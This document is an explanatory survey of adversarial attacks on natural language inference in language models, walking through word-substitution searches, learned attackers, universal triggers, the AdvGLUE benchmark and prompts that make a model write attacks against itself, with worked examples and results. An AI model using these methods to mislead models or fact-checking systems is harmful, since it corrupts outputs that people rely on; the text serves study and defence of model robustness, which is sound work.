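# Adversarial attacks on natural language inference in large language models, and whether larger models resist them better

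## Natural language inference and what it means to attack it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A person or model takes the premise as given and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does neither. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment, and for years it was a standard test of whether a program could handle the meaning of sentences.

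An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes a model answer wrongly. In NLI, the change can be as small as one misspelt word. Large language models learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and they can do NLI from written instructions. An attacker can therefore tamper with the instructions as well as the two texts.

Take this pair:

- Premise: "A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street."
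- Hypothesis: "A man is playing an instrument."

The label is entailment, because a guitar is an instrument. If the hypothesis were "A man is playing for money", the label would be neutral, and if it were "The street is empty", the label would be contradiction. Entailment holds in only one direction here. If the two sentences were swapped, the label would be neutral, because a man with an instrument may have a drum and may be at home.

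### What counts as following

The guitar pair is logically valid if we grant that guitars are instruments, but many pairs labelled as entailment in NLI datasets don't meet that standard. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who organised the first competition on the task, set out its rules in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They told annotators to accept an inference that is very probable even if it is not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis says he died in 1993. He could in theory have survived until 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as entailment because nobody reads the sentence that way. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a later competition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the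 definition that became standard: a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples to each of the logical alternatives. Under strict implication, the text cannot be true while the hypothesis is false, so a self-contradictory text would entail every sentence. Strict implication also excludes inferences that readers ordinarily make. An ordinary reader would infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died, though the sentence would still be true if all had lived. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails that there are Algerians in France only for a reader who knows where Paris is. The paper instead defines entailment by what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring, which keeps the appeal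 to readers but stops common mistakes from counting as entailments.

Because of this looseness, whether an edited pair keeps its old label depends on how people would read it, and no theorem prover can settle that. Korman and colleagues also point out that textual entailment is nonmonotonic, meaning that extra text can cancel an inference that held before. In logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but adding "and so did all the others" to the sentence about the crash removes the inference that some passengers died. An attacker who adds a supposedly harmless sentence to a premise therefore has to check that it doesn't cancel the original inference.

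### Where the pairs come from

Four datasets recur in work on attacks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers were shown photo captions and wrote, for each, one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) merged data from the early competitions into its version of RTE, a small set (about 2,500 training pairs) with only two labels, entailment and not-entailment. QNLI, from the same benchmark, pairs a question with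 a sentence from Wikipedia, and its two labels mark whether the sentence contains the answer.

Researchers still use these old datasets. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, used MNLI, QNLI and RTE as test tasks.

The labels depend partly on convention. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they are about the same event and are neutral otherwise. SNLI largely settles such cases by tying both sentences to the same photograph.

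In the checked parts of SNLI and MNLI, labels were also decided by vote. Five people labelled each pair, and a label needed at least three votes. All five agreed on only about 58% of pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) manually examined 40 MNLI predictions by a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, that had been counted as errors. They found some room for interpretation in every one. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it", 48 of 100 annotators chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. We learn very little when an attack changes a model's answer on a pair like this.

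### How a model arrives at a label

The older approach is to train a classifier on labelled pairs. The simplest model that Williams and colleagues tried turns each word into a list of numbers and adds these lists together to get one per sentence. It then compares the two sentences' lists, and a final layer converts the comparison into a score for each label. Trained on MNLI, it reached about 65% accuracy, compared with about 36% for always giving the most frequent label. Later classifiers start from a model such as BERT, which has already been trained on plain text, and continue its training on the labelled pairs, a step called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned classifier can only output one of its labels.

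A prompted language model needs no such training. Madaan and colleagues gave their models the premise, the hypothesis, three lettered options (A for entailment, B for neutral, C for contradiction) and the word "Answer:". They took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as the next piece of text as its answer. Without demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt, the models did rather badly. Accuracy rose sharply with even one demonstration and levelled off at around ten.

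*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on instructions, writes the input to such a model as $[P, x]$, meaning $P$ followed by $x$. $P$ is the prompt in the narrow sense, the instructions, and $x$ is the sample, which for NLI is the premise and hypothesis together. With demonstrations $E$ in between, the input becomes $[P, E, x]$. For the guitar pair, $P$ might be "Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither", and $x$ would be the two sentences.

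### The attack as a search

Write $f_\theta$ for the model, with $\theta$ standing for everything it learned in training, and $y$ for the correct label. Zhu and colleagues state an attack on a single sample as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta(x + \delta);\, y\big]$$

The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed changes, that makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible. The loss measures how badly the model does on the correct label, and is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 on the guitar pair, the loss is about 0.1. If an edit pushes the probability down to 0.3, the loss rises to about 1.2, and the model answers wrongly because one of the other two labels must now have a higher probability. A drop to 0.4 might not be enough, since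 0.4 can still be the highest of the three. The attacker raises the loss in order to change the predicted label, and attacks usually stop once it changes.

The plus sign is a little misleading because an attacker can't add a small number to a sentence, as they could to the pixels of an image. In practice, the attacker tries edits such as misspellings, synonyms and added phrases, and keeps those that raise the loss.

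For an attack on the instructions, the same change has to work on a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ at once:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P + \delta,\, x]),\, y\big]$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversarial prompt does more harm than an adversarial sample, because one prompt can make a model answer wrongly on many unaltered premise-hypothesis pairs.

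Nearly all the difficulty hides in $\mathcal{C}$. With no limits, the attacker could replace the premise with a different one and "fool" any model. The usual limit is that the correct label must stay the same, and the guitar pair shows how easily an edit can break it:

| Edit | Text after the edit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the premise | "A man is playing a guitr on a crowded street." | Entailment |
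| "Busy" for "crowded" in the premise | "A man is playing a guitar on a busy street." | Entailment |
| "Violin" for "guitar" in the premise | "A man is playing a violin on a crowded street." | Entailment |
| "A violin" for "an instrument" in the hypothesis | "A man is playing a violin." | Contradiction |

Neither the typo nor "busy" would change a human reader's answer, so the attack succeeds if either edit changes the model's. Putting "violin" in the premise changes the meaning but not the label, because a violin is also an instrument. Putting it in the hypothesis changes the label to contradiction, because SNLI's convention is that both sentences describe the same scene, and the man in that scene is playing a guitar. An annotator could choose neutral on the grounds that a crowded street has room for a second musician, but nobody would choose entailment. A model that moves from entailment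 to contradiction here is right, and counting the change as a successful attack would score a correct inference as a failure.

The first three edits could be used in a label-preserving attack, which tries to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. The last could be used in a label-flipping attack, which changes the correct answer and succeeds if the model still gives the old one.

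### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker has access to the victim model's internals. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines this as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and defends the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. For NLI, the useful part is usually the gradient, a measure of how the loss would change if each of the model's internal values shifted slightly. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find single words that break SNLI classifiers when placed in front of any hypothesis. With "nobody" in front, one classifier labelled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. Because "nobody" is a negative word, it is debatable whether "nobody a man is playing an instrument" still has a correct label,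 but other triggers have no such link to negation. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports that "mars" cut a model's accuracy on SNLI's entailment pairs from 91% to about 0.1%. "Sisters", from a baseline of random triggers, cut it to 0.6%, so the gradient search gained little over random triggers on those pairs.

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they go through the same interface that ordinary customers use. It classifies attacks that fall between white-box and black-box as gray-box. Zhu and colleagues chose black-box methods because they work on commercial models whose internals are secret. These methods need many queries, since the attacker tries an edit, reads the answer and tries again.

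An attacker can avoid that cost with a transfer attack, which is built against one model and then used on another. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using two classifiers, and the triggers did the most damage to a third that was not used in the search. Zhu and colleagues found it too expensive to run their search against GPT-4, so they tested it with prompts that had broken ChatGPT. A good result for GPT-4 in that test is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one had searched for GPT-4's own weak points. Large models cost the most to query, so they are the most likely to be tested only with transferred attacks, which can easily bias a comparison between sizes in their favour.

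### Size, and two meanings of "inference"

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Madaan and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The larger versions were more accurate on almost every NLI benchmark. The effect of size is harder to isolate in PromptRobust because its models also differ in training and design. They range from Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, to ChatGPT and GPT-4, for which Zhu and colleagues give no parameter count.

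In engineering, "inference" also means running a trained model to get an output. When NIST writes of "inference-time techniques", it means things done while the model runs, not entailment. A model's *inference ability*, by contrast, is how well it judges what follows from a text.

That ability has practical uses beyond benchmarks. Dagan and his co-organisers had question answering in mind from the start. A system asked what Peugeot makes can accept "cars" if it finds a text about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory, because the text entails the answer. Companies now connect language models to their own databases and documents, as NIST describes, and let them draft answers from what they retrieve. Checking a claim in such an answer against its source is NLI, with the source as premise and the claim as hypothesis. Someone who can reword either one without changing what a human reader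 would conclude might get an unsupported claim accepted or a supported one rejected.

Better accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee better resistance to attack. A model could get the guitar pair right because it has learned that guitars are instruments, or because the two sentences share most of their words. Only the first basis is likely to remain reliable when an attacker searches hard for edits that change the model's answer. Do models that infer better, or that are simply larger, resist these attacks better?

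## Changing words in the premise or hypothesis

Most automatic attacks on NLI classifiers change a few words in either the premise or the hypothesis and leave the other unchanged. With 50 possible replacements for each of three words, a sentence has more than 130,000 versions, far too many to send to a model one by one. The standard black-box search avoids testing them all by changing one word at a time, starting with the word that most affects the model's answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a widely copied version called TextFooler, and later attacks mostly replace one part of it.

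### The search, step by step

TextFooler needs to see the model's confidence in each label, but nothing of its internals. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the confidence in the correct label $Y$ given the text $X$. The attack deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and scores it by how far the confidence falls:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The attack then drops function words such as "a" and "is" and ranks the rest.

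Here is a run on the guitar pair, whose premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street." The attacker changes only the hypothesis. **All the confidence values are invented.**

| Step | Hypothesis sent to the model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A man is playing an instrument | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Delete "man" | A is playing an instrument | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
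| Delete "playing" | A man is an instrument | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Delete "instrument" | A man is playing an | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Replace "instrument" | A man is playing an implement | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Replace "instrument" | A man is playing an apparatus | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Replace "playing" | A man is gaming an apparatus | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Replace "playing" | A man is performing an apparatus | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

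Deleting "instrument" lowers entailment by 0.55 and raises neutral, the new answer, by 0.53, so the word scores 1.08. "Playing" scores 0.20 and "man" 0.12. The attack therefore starts with "instrument" and collects up to 50 words of similar meaning. It discards any that are a different part of speech, such as "instrumental", or that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for comparison.

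Suppose "implement" and "apparatus" remain as candidates. Neither changes the label, so the attack keeps "apparatus", which leaves the model less confident in entailment, and moves on to "playing". Replacing "playing" with "performing" lowers the score for entailment below that for neutral, so the search stops. If several candidates had changed the label, TextFooler would have picked the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original. An attack fails if it runs out of words to replace or reaches any query limit before the label changes.

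The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders "apparatus". This run took eleven queries, including three deletions of function words not shown in the table. Real runs try more candidates, and TextFooler averaged 60 queries per SNLI hypothesis against BERT.

On SNLI, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 89.4% to 4.0%. They changed 18.5% of the words in hypotheses that average eight words, so usually one or two. Much of the drop came from ranking the words to choose which to change. When they changed the same share of words at random, BERT still got 59.2% right. They also concluded that more accurate models are generally harder to attack, but their NLI results support this only weakly. On MNLI, accuracy under attack was 9.6% for BERT and 7.7% for ESIM, an older and less accurate classifier. On SNLI the order reversed, with 4.0% for BERT and 5.1% for ESIM.

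### Where the replacements come from

The simplest replacement is a typo. TextBugger and DeepWordBug, both from 2018, misspell the important words. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists TextBugger's tricks, which include inserting a space into a word, deleting a character, and replacing a character with a neighbouring key or a lookalike, so "foolish" might become "fo01ish". A reader can usually recover the intended word, but a model may have rarely or never seen the misspelt form. Jin and colleagues object that misspelling produces unnatural sentences.

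TextFooler finds replacements using word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together. It uses vectors tuned for synonyms and accepts words whose similarity to the original is above 0.7. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so TextFooler can choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. For example, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

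*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to find replacement words that fit the context. BERT was originally trained to fill in blanked-out words, so it can generate words that suit a particular sentence. The attack leaves the original word in place, because "dog" fits "I like the ___" as well as "cat" does, and takes BERT's most probable words for that position as candidates. A single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position.

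Antonyms are a problem because they also fit the context. Li and colleagues filter them out for sentiment tasks, where replacing "bad" with "good" would change the label, but they don't describe a similar filter for NLI.

On MNLI hypotheses, BERT-ATTACK cut BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% with an average of 19 queries, while TextFooler cut it to 9.6% with 78. On SNLI hypotheses, TextFooler lowered accuracy further, to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-ATTACK. Premises were harder to attack, but BERT-ATTACK had a clearer advantage on them, leaving 11.9% accuracy on MNLI compared with 25.3% for TextFooler. Li and colleagues think premises suit their method because they are longer and give BERT more context.

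They also measured how much less effective an attack is when its examples are reused on a different model. On MNLI, the larger version of BERT had 43% accuracy on examples built against the base version but 13.2% when attacked directly, so testing with transferred examples greatly overstated its robustness.

### Learning the replacements from the victim

All of these attacks propose changes without using the victim model, which serves only to accept or reject them. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from the victim which replacements work. The attacker is itself a BERT model that proposes words, and training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters.

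During training, the attacker picks random positions in a text $x$, samples replacements and sends the edited text $x'$ to the victim. It then receives a reward:

$$r(x', x) = \alpha \, \big[C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')\big] + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{USE}(x', x)$$

The bracketed term is the drop in the victim model's confidence $C$ in the correct label $y$. $\mathrm{USE}$ is the similarity between the two texts, measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between lowering confidence and preserving meaning. For NLI, Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term, so the training reward does not discourage replacements that change the meaning.

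The attacker can't compute how the reward would change with a small change to the text, since that would take the victim's gradients. But it can compute how its own parameters $\theta$ affect the probability $A_\theta(x' \mid x)$ of proposing $x'$. The policy-gradient method needs only that. For a batch of $b$ texts, with one sampled edit $x_i^*$ for each, it moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} r(x_i^*, x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x_i^* \mid x_i)$$

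Suppose the attacker samples "apparatus" to replace "instrument" and the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.52, as in the invented run. The reward is 0.38, and the update makes "apparatus" more probable in similar sentences. If another word raised the confidence to 0.93, the reward would be −0.03 and the update would make that word slightly less probable.

After training, the attack proceeds much like TextFooler. It ranks the tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) by influence, takes the top three, and tries up to 40 learned replacements for each. Chen and colleagues report these results against BERT, attacking only the hypothesis:

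| Attack | SNLI accuracy after attack | SNLI queries | MNLI accuracy after attack | MNLI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |
| Same attacker, untrained | 5.7% | 18 | 3.0% | 14 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.7% | 16 | 7.9% | 19 |
| Four attacks that see only labels | 1.3% | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1,000 |

The MNLI columns cover test data from the same genres as the training data. On test data from other genres, RL-ATTACK left 0.8% with 16 queries.

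The query counts exclude those used in training. This matters little when the target is a small model on the attacker's own computer, but training against a commercial model could be expensive. Most of the TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK figures are identical to those in the original papers, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them and may be comparing attacks on different copies of BERT. One exception is the BERT-ATTACK figure for SNLI, which Chen and colleagues give as 5.7% and the original paper gives as 7.4%.

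Even without training, the attacker beat BERT-ATTACK by a wide margin on MNLI, so training accounts for only about the last two points. Some of the remaining advantage may come from looser limits on which replacements are allowed. In Chen and colleagues' own example, the attack changes a full stop into the letter "g", so that a hypothesis ends in "peopleg", and BERT's prediction changes from entailment at 92% confidence to neutral at 58%. They acknowledge setting no explicit constraint on grammar. They also use similarity scores to judge whether a replacement preserves meaning, and Jin and colleagues had warned that the Universal Sentence Encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences as short as those in NLI datasets.

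The attack targets a small classifier, BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters, roughly one seventieth as many as the smallest Llama 3.1 model. The result shows that a new attack can break an old model with very few resources, but it doesn't show how a large prompted model would do on the same NLI pairs.

### One word for every pair

The attacks described so far are made separately for each premise-hypothesis pair, whereas a universal trigger is the same word or phrase, such as "nobody", used for every pair.

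To find one, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* starts with a placeholder, "the", in front of a batch of hypotheses. The model stores each word as a vector $e$. The search computes the average gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the placeholder's vector, and then looks through the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ for the word that should lower the loss most:

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

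The search minimizes the loss because the loss is computed for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The formula only estimates the effect of a swap, so the search makes the swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Related gradient searches later produced adversarial suffixes that work on large language models.

Triggers lowered accuracy far more on some labels than on others. "Nobody" cut ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs from 84.6% to 0.5%. On contradiction pairs, no trigger that Wallace and colleagues list took any of their three classifiers below 60%. They trace the difference to the training data. In SNLI, "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction, presumably because it gives crowdworkers an easy way to write a false caption. The classifiers learned the association and applied it regardless of the premise. Wallace and colleagues then chose triggers without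 using gradients, by taking words associated with contradiction in the data. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

Classifiers use a different shortcut for entailment, which they tend to choose when the premise and hypothesis share many words. No single word can increase the overlap with every premise, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is why triggers rarely push a model towards entailment.

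A trigger like "nobody" is also easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* notes that simple rules can detect ungrammatical sequences such as "zoning tapping fiennes", an earlier trigger for film reviews. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that worked and still looked natural to people, so defenders can't rely on odd wording to detect an attack.

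*Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that replacing the whole hypothesis can push models towards entailment. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large classified the string "a exceeds lowly herein1974" as entailed by every SNLI premise tested. Such strings had an average success rate above 79% for all six classifiers, and the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were about as easy to fool as the base versions.

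Defenders can train against this attack without a human checking the correct label. Only a statement that is always true could follow from every premise, and these strings contain no statement. In their defence, TUNAS, Lin and colleagues search for new strings at 40 points during fine-tuning and add them to the training data with the label neutral. They avoided adding a trigger to the original hypothesis because the model might learn to ignore the trigger's position.

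TUNAS brought the average success rate below 5% and changed accuracy on ordinary pairs by less than half a percentage point. It also worked for strings much longer than those in training. To check whether the models had only learned to answer "neutral" to gibberish, Lin and colleagues tried grammatical hypotheses that the original models had wrongly accepted for many premises. TUNAS reduced their success too, by 31% for BERT-base on SNLI and 21% for BERT-large, so the protection extended beyond gibberish, though it was weaker there.

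The string that still worked best against BERT-base on SNLI was "human person played outside.", which succeeded on 32% of premises. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so the string may well be true of a fair number of them.

Training against word substitutions has helped much less. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under attack on SNLI rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues got a larger gain on MNLI by retraining against their own attack, from 7.9% to 23.1%. A model can handle nonsense hypotheses with something close to a single rule, but no comparable rule covers synonyms.

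### When a synonym changes the answer

The invented attack on the guitar pair ended with "A man is performing an apparatus." This doesn't clearly follow from the premise, because a guitar is an apparatus only in a loose sense and nobody performs one. The search therefore counted a defensible answer as a mistake.

Word substitutions are unusually likely to change the correct label in NLI. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review leaves it just as positive, and even a loose synonym rarely turns praise into criticism. An NLI label depends on how two texts relate, so a slight change in the meaning of one can change the label. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from entailment to neutral, because the kid may be a boy.

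One of the examples BERT-ATTACK presents has a similar flaw. The premise "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" are labeled a contradiction. The attack changes "some" to "many", and the model's prediction changes to neutral. But "some" and "many" only suggest "not all", so on a strictly logical reading neutral is correct both before and after the edit.

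Human checks suggest that such cases are common. Li and colleagues asked three people to label 100 original and 100 attacked MNLI pairs, and the accuracy of the majority label fell from 90% to 70%. For TextFooler on SNLI, human labels for the original and edited sentences agreed 85% of the time. BERT's accuracy fell much further than people's, so the attacks did fool the models, but the post-attack accuracies of a few per cent overstate the effect.

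Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE to avoid this flaw. The benchmark applies 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including MNLI, QNLI and RTE. They generated most of the examples against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and an example built against one had to fool the other two. They discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers who had passed a test on ordinary GLUE items then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

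About 10% of the examples survived. The paper's breakdown doesn't support the claim in its abstract that around 90% either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples before any person saw them, and failing to fool a second classifier doesn't make an example invalid. People rejected 50–70% of the examples they saw, 30–40% because annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed.

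Even that estimate may be too high for automatic attacks in general. An edit that changes the correct label should make every competent classifier change its answer, so the requirement to fool all three probably let through a disproportionate number of invalid examples. The four-vote rule is also strict for NLI, where annotators often disagree even about unedited pairs.

The kinds of replacement fared very differently. These are the MNLI figures, where agreement is Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

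| Attack | Replacement | Success rate before filtering | Success rate after filtering | Agreement before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typos | 69.4% | 8.9% | 0.53 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words that fit the context | 65.0% | 2.6% | 0.32 |
| TextFooler | Word-vector synonyms | 61.5% | 1.6% | 0.24 |

The typos that Jin and colleagues thought unnatural preserved the label best. People can usually recognize the intended word behind a misspelling, but when a sentence is fluent and one word is slightly wrong, they don't see an error to correct. Wang and colleagues tried rewriting rules designed to keep the meaning exactly, and these changed only 2.3% of the classifiers' correct answers on MNLI. That figure may be low partly because few sentences fit the rules' templates.

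The finished test set has 1,864 examples for MNLI, 968 for QNLI and 304 for RTE, including some from rule-based distractions and tests written by people, which did not go through the filtering. It is hard for the kind of classifier it was built against. The best of the ten that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 60.9%, compared with 92.7% on ordinary GLUE. For a large language model, though, the automatic part of AdvGLUE is a transfer attack, made of edits that exploit weaknesses shared by BERT and RoBERTa. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, extends it with AdvGLUE++, which adds attacks aimed at models that generate text one token at a time, such as Alpaca. Such models are more similar to the GPT models than BERT and RoBERTa are, but an attack built on Alpaca still has to transfer to GPT-4.

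## Attacks written by language models and attacks on the instructions

Word-by-word searches take many queries, which is expensive with a commercial model, and edits borrowed from attacks on BERT test such a model only indirectly. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, avoided both problems by having the target model write the attack. Their method, PromptAttack, gives this model a pair with its correct label and requests a new version that should get a different label. The same model then labels the new version. The attacker needs only a few queries per pair and no access to gradients or confidence scores.

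### What the victim is asked to do

The request has three parts. The *original input* is the pair and its label. In the running example, these are the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street", the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" and the label entailment. The *objective* is to write a new premise that keeps the old meaning but should be classified as neutral or contradiction when paired with the unchanged hypothesis. The *guidance* specifies one kind of change and includes an instruction to output only the new premise. In each pair, PromptAttack changes only the premise (MNLI and RTE) or the question (QNLI).

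The objective is impossible if taken literally, because if the new premise means the same as the old one, the correct label is still entailment. The request also doesn't mention mistakes, so a model that tries to meet the second condition may change the meaning.

Xu and colleagues wrote nine versions of the guidance, three each for characters, words and sentences. The examples here are invented, and all of them leave the label at entailment:

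| Code | Change requested | Guitar premise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Typos in up to two words | A man is playing a guitarr on a crowded street. |
| C2 | Up to two letters changed | A man is playing a guitar on a crowded streat. |
| C3 | Up to two characters added at the end | A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street. :) |
| W1 | Up to two words replaced with synonyms | A man is playing a guitar on a busy street. |
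| W2 | Up to two unimportant words deleted | A man playing a guitar on a crowded street. |
| W3 | Up to two neutral words added | A man is currently playing a guitar on a crowded street. |
| S1 | A meaningless handle added at the end | A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street. @wq7rtz |
| S2 | Paraphrase | On a busy street, a man plays the guitar. |
| S3 | New sentence structure | There is a man playing a guitar on a crowded street. |

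The method has two optional additions. The few-shot variant adds five examples of the requested change to the guidance. The ensemble variant collects all nine versions of a premise and keeps the one most similar to the original among those the model misjudges.

### The fidelity filter

A filter then discards rewrites that have moved too far from the original. For an original text $x$ and a rewrite $\tilde{x}$, it returns

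$$g(x, \tilde{x}) = x + (\tilde{x} - x) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[h_{\text{word}}(x, \tilde{x}) \le \tau_1 \;\wedge\; h_{\text{bert}}(x, \tilde{x}) \ge \tau_2\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the rewrite passes both tests and 0 otherwise. If the rewrite passes, the model receives it. Otherwise, the model receives the original text, and the attack on that pair has failed.

The first test limits the share of changed words, $h_{\text{word}}$, to 15% for character and word changes but sets no such limit for sentence changes. The guitar premise has ten words, so a rewrite passes with one changed word but not with two, although several of the instructions allow two.

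The second test uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity. A RoBERTa model turns every word into a vector of length 1, so that multiplying two vectors gives a similarity of at most 1. With $l$ words in the original and $\tilde{l}$ in the rewrite,

$$p = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i} \max_{j} v_i^\top \tilde{v}_j, \qquad q = \frac{1}{\tilde{l}}\sum_{j} \max_{i} v_i^\top \tilde{v}_j, \qquad h_{\text{bert}} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

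Here $p$ is the average similarity between each original word and the closest word in the rewrite, and $q$ is the same average with the two texts swapped. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau_2$ at the average score of the AdvGLUE examples for each task, about 0.93 for MNLI.

An average over ten words is a weak guard against one bad word. Suppose "selling" replaces "playing" in the guitar premise, the other nine words match perfectly and the two verbs have a similarity of only 0.5. Then $p$ and $q$ are both 0.95, and the rewrite passes. But a man selling a guitar may not be playing anything, so the correct label is now neutral. (In a real calculation the other nine vectors would shift a little too, because RoBERTa reads each word in context.)

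Some of the published examples have this flaw. One review calls a film with "virtually no interesting elements" an endurance challenge. GPT-3.5 rewrote the sentence to call the challenge "exhilarating", then labelled the review positive, and Xu and colleagues present this as a successful attack. Human annotators like those used for AdvGLUE could have caught the change in meaning, but PromptAttack relies on the automatic filter.

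### Which changes worked

This table gives the attack success rate against GPT-3.5, meaning the share of originally correct answers that each change turned wrong after filtering. The first figure in each cell is for guidance without examples and the second for guidance with five:

| Change | MNLI (same genres as training) | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, typos | 14.3% / 14.8% | 8.6% / 8.4% | 10.0% / 10.5% |
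| C2, letters | 17.8% / 17.5% | 11.1% / 12.6% | 11.7% / 18.5% |
| C3, added characters | 12.5% / 13.1% | 7.3% / 9.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% |
| W1, synonyms | 4.3% / 8.8% | 3.8% / 5.9% | 2.5% / 6.5% |
| W2, deleted words | 5.6% / 9.0% | 4.2% / 8.5% | 4.9% / 8.3% |
| W3, added words | 10.4% / 12.0% | 7.6% / 9.4% | 4.4% / 7.5% |
| S1, handle | 13.9% / 15.4% | 8.9% / 10.5% | 12.2% / 14.8% |
| S2, paraphrase | 8.8% / 11.2% | 7.9% / 5.8% | 10.3% / 11.6% |
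| S3, new structure | 11.1% / 8.9% | 9.8% / 9.4% | 10.2% / 12.7% |

Changing one or two letters was the most successful attack on MNLI and RTE. It was also well ahead on QNLI with examples, but without examples the meaningless handle did slightly better. Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level changes are the strongest, but their average includes film reviews, where S3 succeeded 48.9% of the time with examples. On MNLI without examples, the average success rate was 14.9% for the three character changes and 11.3% for the three sentence changes.

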